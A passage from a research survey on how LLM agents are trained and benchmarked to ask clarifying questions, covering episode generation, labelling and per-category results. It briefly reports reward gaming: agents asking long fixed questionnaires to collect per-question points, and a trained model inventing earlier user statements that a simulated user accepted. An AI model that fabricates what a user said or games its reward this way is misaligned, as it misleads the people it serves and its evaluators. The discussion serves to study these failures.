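Less obviously, episodes that combine preferences at random can't teach a model to infer one preference from another. Real preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Bose and colleagues built a system called CAPE that learns such correlations from complete preference profiles, asks a new user five questions, and predicts the user's other preferences. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with every preference known, CAPE averaged 80.8 over four sets of problems. Without the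 correlations, it stayed close to the score for assuming that everyone has average preferences, no matter how many questions it asked.

When a preference is unreachable, UserBench has the user volunteer it. This keeps the conversation moving, but doesn't make an arbitrary preference any more sensible. Taking preferences from real material is better. In DiscoverLLM, they all come from one finished work, so they are at least compatible with one another. *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, another travel benchmark, collects them from real scenarios. Kim and colleagues also exclude from their scores any preference that no tested model uncovered. That is fair for comparing those models, but it hides preferences that a better model would have found.

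### Scores that reward long questionnaires

By default, UserBench gives an agent 0.2 points for each successful question about a preference and doesn't penalize extra turns. In the largest scenarios, which have 12 preferences, asking about all of them earns 2.4 points, as much as recommending a suitable option for all three parts of the trip, at 0.8 points each. The agent therefore has no reason to stop asking before its turns run out.

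Rewarding only the final response doesn't guarantee useful questions either. Bose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with five questions per conversation, and it learned to ask a fixed set of questions. On one set of maths problems, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. In a medical example, eight users with different preferences all got the same first three questions, and each user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference. The researchers think this happened because a single reward at the end doesn't show which questions helped. The model averaged 68.5 on the scale above, compared with 75.5 for assuming average preferences and asking nothing. CAPE's well-chosen questions added only about five points to that baseline.

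When Bose and colleagues tried a more cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers, the model learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. They then switched to a simulated user that answers briefly and volunteers no extra information.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of questions, as CAPE does with a maximum of five, though any fixed limit is too high for some users and too low for others. Sun and colleagues instead penalize questions based on the effort they require. They deduct 0.1 points for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one the user would have to check documentation or code to answer. Questions the user can answer from the full request carry no penalty, so this wouldn't discourage a long list of easy ones.

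*UserRL* discounts rewards that come later in the conversation. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, asking the hotel question and then booking is worth 0.9, compared with 0.76 for booking immediately, so the agent should ask. If the multiplier were 0.7, asking first would be worth only 0.7, so the agent should book immediately. Discounting therefore penalizes every question, including the easy ones. With discounting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.57 on the travel test, compared with 0.51 when the rewards were added up.

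UserBench (Qian et al.) also suggests penalizing correct recommendations that the agent reached with too little conversation. This would discourage lucky guesses, but it would also penalize an agent that had rightly decided a question wasn't worth asking. If the burden of asking the user about the hotel is greater than 0.24, the agent should book the quiet one without asking.

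## Generating episodes from a category and labelling them

A developer who wants an episode for a particular category can take a full request and remove a detail that belongs to that category, or have a person or a language model write an unclear request from scratch. Removing a detail leaves a record of what is missing, while writing from scratch can produce ambiguities that removal rarely would, such as a pronoun with two possible referents. With either method, the finished request may be clear, or may have a different ambiguity from the one on its label.

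### Removing a detail from a full request

Pu and colleagues made LHAW's variants by removing parts of a full request. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits the request into segments, which are short phrases that each carry one piece of information. It labels each segment with a dimension (goal, constraint, input or context) and a narrower type, such as a time range or a file format. If the task comes with a recorded solution or a list of checks, the model can also note which of them depend on the segment.

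The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how much harm a wrong value would do: 1 means that the task fails, 0.5 that the result is worse, and 0 that the difference is cosmetic. Guessability measures whether the agent could recover the right value without being told. An arbitrary name for an output file gets 0, an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 0.5, and an obvious default gets 1. The two scores combine into a priority:

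$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

With plausible scores, the Berlin request would come out like this:

| Segment | Dimension | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the Berlin team" | Context | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "leaving out customer names" | Constraint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "third-quarter" | Constraint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "two-page" | Constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
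| "Email" (not chat) | Context | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The priority can take only these four values, so ties are common. The missing recipient and the missing ban tie for the highest priority, even though an agent will probably notice the first and has no reason to suspect the second. The formula accounts for whether the agent could work out a missing value, but not whether it could tell that the value is missing. That is acceptable for measuring how much damage a gap does. For training, it would favor arbitrary hidden rules, so a developer should probably add a third score for how easily the agent could notice the gap.

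Next, the model rewrites the request by deleting the segment or replacing it with either vague wording or a generic phrase. The last two columns below come from one of LHAW's spreadsheet tasks.

| Strategy | Berlin request | Header color | Alignment of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "to the Berlin team" | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Delete | No recipient | No color | "in their cells" |
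| Vague | "to the team" | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic | "to the appropriate people" | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

The model also writes down the questions a good agent should ask and what is likely to go wrong if it doesn't ask them. To make a task harder, the developer can remove more than one segment. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of variants unaided when one detail was missing and 38.7% when two were.

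### Why vague wording can mislead more than deletion

A missing detail can be harder to notice when vague wording replaces it than when it is simply deleted. "Email the summary to the team" reads like a complete instruction, so an agent that sees only one likely team, perhaps the one that got the last report, may send the email without considering others.

Pu and colleagues tested each strategy on about 230 variants of office tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It solved 29.6% of tasks after deletion and 19.2% after vague rewording, a difference of about 24 tasks. But it solved 27.5% after generic rewording, which also hides the gap, so hiding the gap is at best part of the explanation. The difference may depend on the exact phrases the generator produced.

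The strategy also affects what the agent should ask. If the recipient is deleted, the agent should ask an open question, but if it is replaced with "the team", the agent can offer a choice when the company has several teams. LHAW would label both variants "context", so a developer who wants the agent to practise both kinds of question should record the strategy as well as the dimension.

### Sorting variants by trial runs

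Pu and colleagues test whether a removed detail matters by running an agent on each variant three times and recording which checks it passes. A variant is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the runs don't all end the same way, and benign if every run succeeds. They discard a variant as a new task if every run fails in the same way but the agent properly did the shortened task. Of 233 variants made by deletion, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

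This filter would probably discard the version of the Berlin request that omits the ban on customer names, so one of the two highest-priority details would yield no episode. The filter therefore removes more episodes from some categories than from others, and it is especially likely to remove those that hide a prohibition.

Three runs are also too few to label a variant confidently. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the variant will be labelled outcome-critical. More runs would make this error less likely but take more compute, which matters for long tasks.

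### Writing an unclear request from scratch

A developer who writes an episode from scratch works in the reverse order, starting with a category, such as an expression that could refer to several things. The developer then supplies a context in which the request is unclear and a hidden intention for the simulated user. There is no full request to compare against, so someone also has to check that the request really is unclear.

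He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, found this check essential when building ClariEdge, a dataset for assistants that answer questions using retrieved documents. They had Mistral Large 3, an open model, read existing conversations and write a final question about a type of thing the conversation had mentioned several examples of. The question was supposed to leave open which example the user meant. For longer conversations, the model also reasoned step by step, checked its questions and revised them.

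The researchers then read every question and found that many were clear. In one conversation, the assistant had just explained what bots are, and the generated question was "What are their capabilities?" Here "their" can only mean the bots, though it would be ambiguous out of context. In other conversations, the question applied to everything under discussion. Someone who asks "Which one has the best battery life?" wants a comparison, so it would make no sense to ask which product they mean.

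He and colleagues don't give a failure rate, but it can be roughly estimated from their test set, which contains 79 of these clear questions and 58 ambiguous ones from the same process. If the researchers kept most of what they reviewed, more than half of the generated questions were not ambiguous. A developer who skipped the review would train a model to ask about things the user had already settled.

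The failures were useful as hard negatives, meaning clear requests that look ambiguous. The researchers fine-tuned Granite 4.0 Micro, a small IBM model, with and without them. The model trained with hard negatives recognized 87.3% of such questions as clear, compared with 35.4% for the model trained without them. The model trained without them caught more of the truly ambiguous questions (97.1% against 84.6%), because it called almost any question with an unclear-looking reference ambiguous. Accuracy on ordinary clear questions barely differed between the two, so leaving out the hard negatives had not made the model more inclined to ask in general.

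Larger models that were only prompted made the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of the ambiguous questions but recognized only 48.1% of the hard negatives as clear. A slightly newer Granite model, fine-tuned on the full dataset, scored 91.3% and 96.2% on the same two measures. Part of that lead may come from learning the researchers' conventions about borderline cases, which the larger models had to infer from a short prompt.

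The fine-tuned model's perfect score on the 196 test questions that came with documents is less impressive than it sounds. None of these questions were hard negatives. Annotators wrote the ambiguous ones specially, from lists of parks, languages and so on, and a program attached them to existing conversations, while the clear ones were already part of their conversations. A model could therefore learn to spot the specially written questions without considering whether the documents left them ambiguous.

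A safer way to write episodes from scratch is to start with a known ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) took groups of Wikipedia entries that share a name and had GPT-4o write questions about them. "What does Billy Preston play?" could be about a basketball player or a musician. Adding "the musician" makes the question clear and gives a matching example that the assistant should answer directly. The label follows from the entries, so GPT-4o doesn't have to judge its own questions, although the researchers still checked every one. The method works for names but would be hard to extend to goals or constraints, because there is no similar reference source for the details people forget to mention.

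### How reliable the labels are

Even a request with a real gap may have the wrong label, because the definitions overlap. In LHAW, a missing recipient fits both the goal dimension (whom "the summary" is for) and the context dimension (who "the team" is). Length has the same problem, since LHAW mentions it under goals but treats numeric limits as constraints.

Removing one detail can also weaken another. In the spreadsheet task, deleting "horizontally centered" was supposed to hide how to align the values, but the remaining instruction, "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", no longer mentions alignment. The episode is still labelled "constraint", even though the agent has lost the purpose of the step as well as the method. The generic wording "suitably aligned" fits the label better because it hides only the method. Such side effects are harder to spot when the generator removes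 two details at once.

The same model often creates a gap and labels it. In LHAW, Gemini 3 Flash does both, and it also judges which variants are new tasks. If it used the wrong meaning of "context", it would generate faulty context gaps and label them consistently, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Trial runs wouldn't catch it either, because they only test whether a missing detail matters. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had GPT-4o make trivia questions ambiguous and then judge whether it had succeeded. They worried that the model would approve its own work, so they reviewed the questions that passed themselves.

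Published agreement figures are high. In He and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 80 questions as ambiguous or clear and agreed on 76, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But all four disagreements were among the 20 hard negatives, so they disagreed on a fifth of the questions that were difficult to label. In Lee and colleagues' study, two researchers sorted 150 questions into four classes and agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.81. People who hadn't helped to write the definitions would probably agree less often.

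Neither figure covers the distinctions an agent taxonomy needs, such as goal versus constraint. Pu and colleagues report no agreement figure for their dimensions and leave comparison with human-made gaps to future work. A simple way to check the labels would be to show a different model or a person the full and weakened requests without the label and see whether they pick the same category. Requests that get two different labels could keep both. Scoring an episode depends less on the label than on the removed text and the question that would recover it, but the label becomes more important when a developer wants to control how many episodes of each category a model sees.

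The source tasks also limit that control. LHAW's final set of 85 office variants contains no context gaps, so a developer who needed them would have to find other source tasks or write new ones.

### Do category labels lead to better questions?

In *Clarifying Ambiguities*, Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025) tested whether a model asks better questions if it first names the type of ambiguity. Their three types describe what the question should do. A semantic question settles what a word or name means, a specifying question narrows the request, and a generalizing question broadens it. For a search on "mirror effect in small room", a specifying question might ask about mirror placement, and a generalizing one might ask whether the user wants help with interior design.

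In their method, AT-CoT, the model predicts which types of ambiguity apply, explains how it will clarify the request and then writes its questions. The researchers compared this with three other prompts on Llama 3 8B, a small, older model. For each request, they took the generated question closest in meaning to a human-written one and scored the similarity out of 100.

| Prompt | Qulac (web searches) | ClariQ (web searches) | RaoCQ (technical forum posts) |
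|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| Same, with definitions of the types | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| Reason freely, then write | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| AT-CoT | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

The definitions helped only when the model had to apply them. For the requests that annotators considered most ambiguous, AT-CoT scored 82.4, compared with 78.0 for free reasoning. However, the score counts only the best match, which favors varied questions, and a model that considers both narrowing and broadening a request will produce more variety. AT-CoT may therefore have scored higher without asking better questions on average.

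The practical benefit was smaller. The researchers had a simulated user answer one question, rewrote the search to include the answer, and measured how well the results were ranked. On an older set of web searches, the score was 0.123 without a question, 0.232 with a question from the plain prompt and 0.244 with one from AT-CoT. Most of the gain therefore came from asking any reasonable question. After three rounds of questions, AT-CoT and the plain prompt scored almost the same (0.213 and 0.212).

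This is mild evidence for including the category in the example responses used for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model names the type of ambiguity before asking about it. But Tang, Soulier and Guigue only prompted their model, and a trained model may learn to find the right question without naming the type first.

### A taxonomy based on conflicting answers

How useful the labels are may depend on the taxonomy. Lee and colleagues argue that most taxonomies describe kinds of ambiguity without giving a test for whether a question is ambiguous. They call a question ambiguous if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer could be Tbilisi or Atlanta, but "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct.

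This test changes many existing labels. When the researchers rechecked a sample of questions from AmbigNQ, a well-known dataset of ambiguous questions, they relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and only 15 the other way. The 206 were about a third of the sample's questions originally labelled ambiguous.

Their taxonomy has two ambiguous classes, for questions that are visibly broken or incomplete and for well-formed questions with conflicting answers, and two unambiguous classes, for questions with a fixed answer and for open ones such as "How should I organize my desk?" They compared it with earlier taxonomies by putting each one into the same prompt and having a model classify and respond to the same questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

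| Taxonomy in the prompt | F1, ambiguous | F1, unambiguous | Similarity of clarifying questions to references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER | 69.6 | 36.7 | 81.3 |
| The three types from AT-CoT | 65.8 | 17.1 | 86.2 |
| Defects in questions to a company assistant | 67.9 | 28.4 | 83.2 |
| Conflicting answers | 75.3 | 64.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison of F1 scores is somewhat unfair because the correct labels follow Lee and colleagues' own definition, and their taxonomy is the only one of the four designed with classes for unambiguous questions. A model given only a list of ambiguity types will tend to find ambiguity in every question. The quality of the clarifying questions is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the new taxonomy scored only half a point higher than AT-CoT's types, and slightly lower with an even older model, Llama 2 7B. The clearest lesson for a developer is to include a "nothing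 is missing" category in any prompt that labels requests.

Lee and colleagues also built a detector, ARCHIVE, that could help filter generated requests. It first removes visibly broken questions. For the rest, it has a language model list possible answers, uses a second model to check each pair for contradictions, and classifies the question from the resulting pattern. It was almost perfect on broken questions but scored an F1 of only 65.9 on well-formed ambiguous ones, so it might reduce human review but couldn't replace it.

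The conflict test suits factual questions better than requests to act. A two-page summary and a nine-page one could both validly answer "summarize the revenue figures", so the test would probably class the request as open and unambiguous, even if the user has a strict page limit. The researchers also excluded questions whose answers depend on who is asking, where clarification helps most. A developer could use the test to check lexical and referential episodes, but it would wrongly reject many episodes about preferences and constraints.

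### Ambiguity that depends on the model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that no fixed label can be right for every model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means. They argue that a model that knows only the second answer has no choice to make.

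They write 𝒲(*x*) for all the correct answers to a question *x*, and define the answers available to a particular model as

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \{\,y \in \mathcal{W}(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*. (In practice, "above zero" means more than negligible.) The model should abstain if this set is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask if it contains several.

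Their method, CircleClar, estimates the set by having the model list plausible answers and write a more specific question for each. If the model suggests Holloway, it might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" The model then answers the new question several times, and CircleClar keeps Holloway only if it is the most common answer and comes up often enough. This filters out many invented answers. CircleClar gave the most accurate sets in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage shrank as models improved. On AMBROSIA's database questions, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 when it listed all plausible answers once and 48.6 with CircleClar.

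The rule for when to ask is hard to accept as a training target because it would reward a model that knows only the 2016 film for answering "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who has just watched the 1967 one. A model could ask "Which film?" without knowing either actor, and then look up the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer. Those readings are often the ones that matter for agents, which may need to look up information that isn't in the model's memory, such as the two Annas in the address book.

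But the objection does apply to labels that come from trial runs. Among LHAW's coding variants, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 labelled outcome-critical and all of the others. This matches the label definitions so exactly that the labels probably came from GPT-5.2's own runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 variants without asking anything. Training Sonnet on these labels would push it to ask about details that it could often manage without. Developers should therefore run the trials on the model they plan to train and repeat them as it improves, since it may later be able to look around and fill a gap that it once had to ask about.

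## Which categories models handle worst

No category is the worst in every comparison, because the studies measure different steps at which a model can fail: noticing the gap, deciding to ask, asking about the right thing and using the answer. A model can easily notice one kind of gap but never ask about it, or often ask about another kind but ask the wrong question. The results make more sense when sorted by step. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures describe older systems better than current ones.

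### Noticing the gap

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared eight categories, grouped into three dimensions. In "epistemic misalignment", the query conflicts with what the model knows or contradicts itself. In "linguistic ambiguity", the words have several readings. In "aleatoric output", a form of missing information, the words are clear but the answer depends on a detail the query leaves out.

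The researchers asked five models, all from 2023, whether each query was ambiguous. The table gives results for the strongest overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the models reasoned step by step in this test.)

| Dimension | Category | Example | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Unfamiliar | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" | 60.0% | 50% |
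| Epistemic | Contradiction | A labelling task whose examples conflict | 38.0% | 50% |
| Linguistic | Lexical | "Source of Nile" (the river or a board game) | 58.8% | 50% |
| Linguistic | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | 50.8% | 50% |
| Aleatoric | Who | Gifts for my mother | 68.8% | 80% |
| Aleatoric | When | Argentina's goals in the World Cup | 65.0% | 80% |
| Aleatoric | Where | How to reach New York | 63.1% | 80% |
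| Aleatoric | What | Who played Thanos, with no version given | 65.4% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues call the model's performance on missing details excellent, but the last column suggests otherwise. Each of those four categories has 200 ambiguous queries, and all four share the same 800 clear ones, so a model that labeled every query clear would have scored higher.

The published accuracy and F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how often the model flagged queries as ambiguous. For missing places, it flagged about 30 of the 200 ambiguous queries (15%) and about 199 of the 800 clear ones (25%). It did about as badly on missing times, caught about 27% of the "what" queries, and did best on missing personal details, at about 43%.

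All five models performed at chance on the "semantic" category, which consists of unclear pronouns. Models have since improved. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, recognized most ambiguous pronouns in the test described earlier, although it also questioned many clear ones.

A fairer comparison would put every kind of ambiguity into the same tasks, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, do for code. Their benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 programming tasks, each with four ambiguous versions:

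- **Lexical:** "pattern" could mean a literal piece of text or a search expression.
- **Syntactic:** in "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", "it" could be the sorted list or the original.
- **Semantic:** removing "duplicate occurrences" could mean dropping every repeated number or keeping one copy of each.
- **Vagueness:** the request asks for the product of the digits, when the user wants only the odd digits.

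Five models judged whether each version was ambiguous: GPT-4 (March 2023), CodeLlama 34B (August 2023), Claude 3.5 (June 2024), Qwen2.5-Coder (September 2024) and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024). Their yes-or-no verdicts were almost useless. Claude 3.5 flagged 94–100% of the ambiguous versions in every category, but only about half of the versions it flagged were ambiguous, the same as if it had flagged every version.

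How often a model pointed to the phrase that caused the problem is a more informative measure. The table shows the average of this rate for each category, next to the harm the category did when the models simply wrote the code. Harm is the median drop, in percentage points, in the share of programs that passed their tests, and it includes a sixth model, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). Both columns are calculated from the published results for the two sets of 164 tasks that people checked individually.

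| Category | Fall in pass rate, HumanEval tasks | Source located, HumanEval tasks | Fall in pass rate, BigCodeBench tasks | Source located, BigCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5.5 | 52% | 5.5 | 28% |
| Syntactic | 3.3 | 32% | 0.2 | 27% |
| Semantic | 3.5 | 46% | 6.8 | 55% |
| Vagueness | 9.0 | 53% | 2.9 | 31% |

In both sets, the category that lowered accuracy the most was also the one in which models most often located the source of the ambiguity. Ranking categories by lost accuracy would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by how well models recognize them. Perhaps an ambiguity is easier to notice when it changes the program a lot.

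The most harmful category also changed with the source tasks. Vagueness reduced performance most for five of the six models on HumanEval, while semantic ambiguity did so for all six on a further 976 BigCodeBench tasks that nobody checked individually. Some of the drop from vagueness isn't really due to ambiguity, since nobody reading "the product of the digits" would suspect that even digits are excluded.

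(Medians are safer than averages here because of GPT-4. On BigCodeBench it lost 27–32 points in every category, while no other model lost much more than 10 in any. Such a uniform loss suggests that something besides the ambiguity went wrong.)

People and models also identify different kinds of ambiguity. Su and Cardie took questions that ten models, released between about 2023 and 2025, had correctly judged ambiguous, and sorted the models' explanations by type. Almost all the models cited shared names more often than people did, with GPT-4 showing the largest difference. They also cited multiple versions of the same work somewhat more often, and scope, or the level of detail wanted, much less often. GPT-5 did the sorting, so some of these differences may come from how it applied the labels.

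### Deciding to ask

The models that Su and Cardie tested seldom asked about ambiguities they could recognize. Even the model that asked most often did so on only about 28 of the 575 ambiguous questions, too few to compare categories. Supplying Wikipedia passages usually made the models ask even less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, presumably because the passages made the questions look answerable.

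*ClarifyMT-Bench* makes the comparison possible by telling models to choose between asking and answering. This instruction makes them ask far more often, so its results are better evidence of which categories prompt a question than of how often a user would see one. The benchmark has 85 ambiguous queries for each of 12 subtypes, which belong to four of its five ambiguity types. The fifth type, interactional ambiguity, comes from the simulated user's replies, which may be vague, irrelevant, contradictory or wrong.

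The ten models are GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 and 2025. These are their average scores, calculated from the published results.

| Type | Subtype | Example | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | "Please tell me about the seal." | 76% | 53% | 37% |
| Linguistic | Syntactic | "List movies from the 1990s starring actors from Canada." | 73% | 53% | 50% |
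| Linguistic | Semantic | "Is New York the largest city?" | 77% | 54% | 45% |
| Intent | Goal | "Help me write a report." | 96% | 68% | 70% |
| Intent | Scope | "Tell me about quantum computing." | 54% | 36% | 22% |
| Intent | Conflict | Summarize a novel without omitting anything | 82% | 58% | 58% |
| Contextual | Entity | "Who is the real Spider-Man?" | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Contextual | Spatial | "Tell me how to reach London." | 64% | 45% | 44% |
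| Contextual | Temporal | "I need the weather forecast for New York." | 81% | 55% | 57% |
| Epistemic | Knowledge gap | "You remember the new update, right?" | 95% | 63% | 76% |
| Epistemic | Unfamiliarity | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" | 82% | 59% | 56% |
| Epistemic | Value | "Recommend a good movie." | 83% | 60% | 48% |

Every opening query is supposed to be ambiguous, so the turn 1 score is the share of queries on which a model asked for clarification. Scope had the lowest scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification on 97.6% of queries with unclear goals but only 27.1% of those with unclear scope, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 16.5% of queries with unclear scope.

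Whether that is a failure is debatable. Most people who ask about quantum computing would be happy with a short introduction and could then ask for more. Every opening query in the benchmark is unclear, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model that judges well when to ask from one that is careless, and a model that always asked would score 100% on turn 1.

The low score for unclear entities is harder to excuse, because a wrong guess gives the user facts about the wrong person. The score also contrasts with the explanations Su and Cardie studied, in which models readily attributed ambiguity to shared names. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, but their results are consistent with models detecting that a name is ambiguous and answering anyway.

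*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* compares when people and models ask for clarification, using 100 conversations from Minecraft, a building game, in which an architect can see the target structure and a builder has to make it. The builders often asked about the task itself, but the researchers found only one case where an ambiguous "this" or "that" was even near the subject of a later clarification question. The models, which included Llama 2 13B (2023) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), asked more about references and less about the task.

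In one conversation, the architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work, while a model asked which block the architect meant. That question was useful, but many of the ambiguous references were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to. Mistakes also do little harm in Minecraft, so people's habits there are a poor guide to what an agent should do before it sends an email. The sample is also small, with only 40 ambiguous references of the kinds studied.

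The newer agents in AM-Bench also asked far more often about missing goals than about missing constraints.

### Asking about the right thing

A model that decides to ask a clarifying question can still ask about something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues examined 400 unhelpful questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 from each category. When the query lacked a detail such as a time or place, 52% of the unhelpful questions were about the wrong aspect of the query. In the other two dimensions, the questions were mostly too general or about something the user had already said. This fits the earlier point that missing details, unlike ambiguities, aren't visible in the text.

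*ClarifyMT-Bench* also tests question quality, with GPT-4.1 grading 30 cases per subtype. Scores were highest where the missing information was concrete, such as an entity, and lower where the model had to infer an intention or preference. The grades are only a rough guide, since their correlation with human grades was 0.66.

The most detailed breakdown comes from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers programming. It deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 problems, making 690 gaps of ten types. At each step, a model had to either ask one question or write the code. A gap counted as a hit if the model asked the question the researchers wrote for it.

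The comparison of types used GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B (all 2025), without extended reasoning. The last column below gives the calculated minimum number of gaps that could produce the percentage.

| Type | Example question | Best hit rate | Smallest possible group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should it print? | 100% | 1 |
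| Units | Is the result in seconds or minutes? | 66.7% | 3 |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element active? | 16.7% | 6 |
| Comparison rules | How should ties be broken? | 12.5% | 8 |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one by one or together? | Above 0% for only two models | – |

GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek had the highest rates for precision and units, while Qwen scored 0% on both. Only DeepSeek and Claude scored above 0% on ordering and atomicity.

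Fang and colleagues conclude that models handle explicit, local details better than hidden logic. That may be right, but terminology and output format are the most common types in the benchmark, and judging by the percentages, some of the others seem to be very rare. Suppose the units category has three gaps, with two hits, and the comparison rules category has eight, with one. The 95% confidence intervals would then run from about 9% to 99% for units and from below 1% to 53% for comparison rules. These intervals overlap so much that even a difference this large could be due to chance.

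A model can have a low hit rate because it asks too few questions or because it asks the wrong ones. The average task had 1.65 gaps, but Claude asked only 0.29 questions per task, so it missed most gaps by not asking. Reasoning didn't help Claude, which asked slightly fewer questions with it (0.24 per task). Gemini asked 2.22 questions per task and still missed most gaps, so its questions were poorly targeted.

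The paper also reports that models do much worse when a task has several gaps, but the second gap doesn't seem to have made the first harder to find. Gemini asked the right question on 27% of tasks with one gap and both right questions on 8% of tasks with two. A model with a 27% chance of finding each gap independently would find both in about 7% of cases (0.27²).

### Using the answer

There is much less evidence by category on whether models use the answers they get. When Fang and colleagues gave models the right questions and the answers to them, the models' code passed only slightly less often than code written from the full problem. That suggests using the answer is the easiest of the four steps, at least when the answer is short and exact.

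The later turns of *ClarifyMT-Bench* test whether a model asks again after the user replies. If the user gives a precise answer or refuses to say more, the model should answer the original query. If the reply is vague, irrelevant, contradictory or wrong, it should usually keep asking. After a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice in only 36.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 48.7%, because they asked another question instead of answering. Qwen 2.5 7B, which tended to answer no matter what the user said, was right in 96.6%. Some of the extra questions were probably sensible, since one precise answer is seldom enough to write a report.

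The benchmark's turn 2 scores seem to count a model as right only if it was also right on turn 1. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, was right on 87.4% of first turns and 57.9% of replies. Multiplying these gives 50.6%, which matches its published turn 2 score, and the same calculation comes close for the other nine models. The paper takes the sharp drop in scores after the first turn as evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on, but this scoring method could explain at least part of the drop.

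If that is how the scores work, dividing turn 2 by turn 1 shows how well models did once they had asked a first question. The result is between 66% and 73% for every subtype, so most of the difference between categories on turn 2 was already there on turn 1. (Some differences may be hidden, because a model that is keen to ask gains with unhelpful users and loses with precise ones.)

Turn 3 covers only the unhelpful users. Among conversations that began with a question, models were still on track in about 80% of those about a knowledge gap, 74% of those about a goal, 45% of those about unclear entities, and 40% of those about scope. In the last two categories, a model that gets a useless reply can pick an interpretation and answer, and many evidently did.

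### Why the results do not give a ranking

The studies use the same words for different things, and the meaning of "semantic" varies most. Zhang and colleagues use it for unclear pronouns. *ClarifyMT-Bench* uses it for unclear criteria, such as whether the "largest" city has the most people or the most land. In Orchid it means a phrase with two readings, and an unclear pronoun is an example of syntactic ambiguity. Su and Cardie use it for any ambiguity that comes from the wording, including translation.

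Averaging the "semantic" results would therefore combine a category where models performed at chance, one in the middle of the range, and one where models located the source of the ambiguity better than in most other categories. Results from newer benchmarks are no easier to combine. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) has a separate category for criteria, including those for ranking results, which Fang and colleagues would probably classify as comparison rules. *ClarEval* (2026) divides requests to coding agents into missing goals, missing premises and ambiguous terminology. One of its measures is how many turns an agent takes to recover the missing information, and an agent could do well on it while seldom asking for clarification.

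Small samples are a problem outside Fang and colleagues' benchmark too. With 85 queries per subtype, a difference of less than about 15 points between two subtypes for one model could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70-point gap between goals and scope is real, but the 2.3-point gap between its scores on syntactic (74.1%) and semantic (71.8%) ambiguity is too small to interpret.

### Do models ask only about obvious gaps?

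Several of these results suggest that models ask about obvious missing values, such as a unit or a number of decimal places, but miss gaps in hidden logic or unstated rules. The hit rates in programming and the scores for question quality fit this pattern. AM-Bench also fits, since agents almost never asked about unstated rules.

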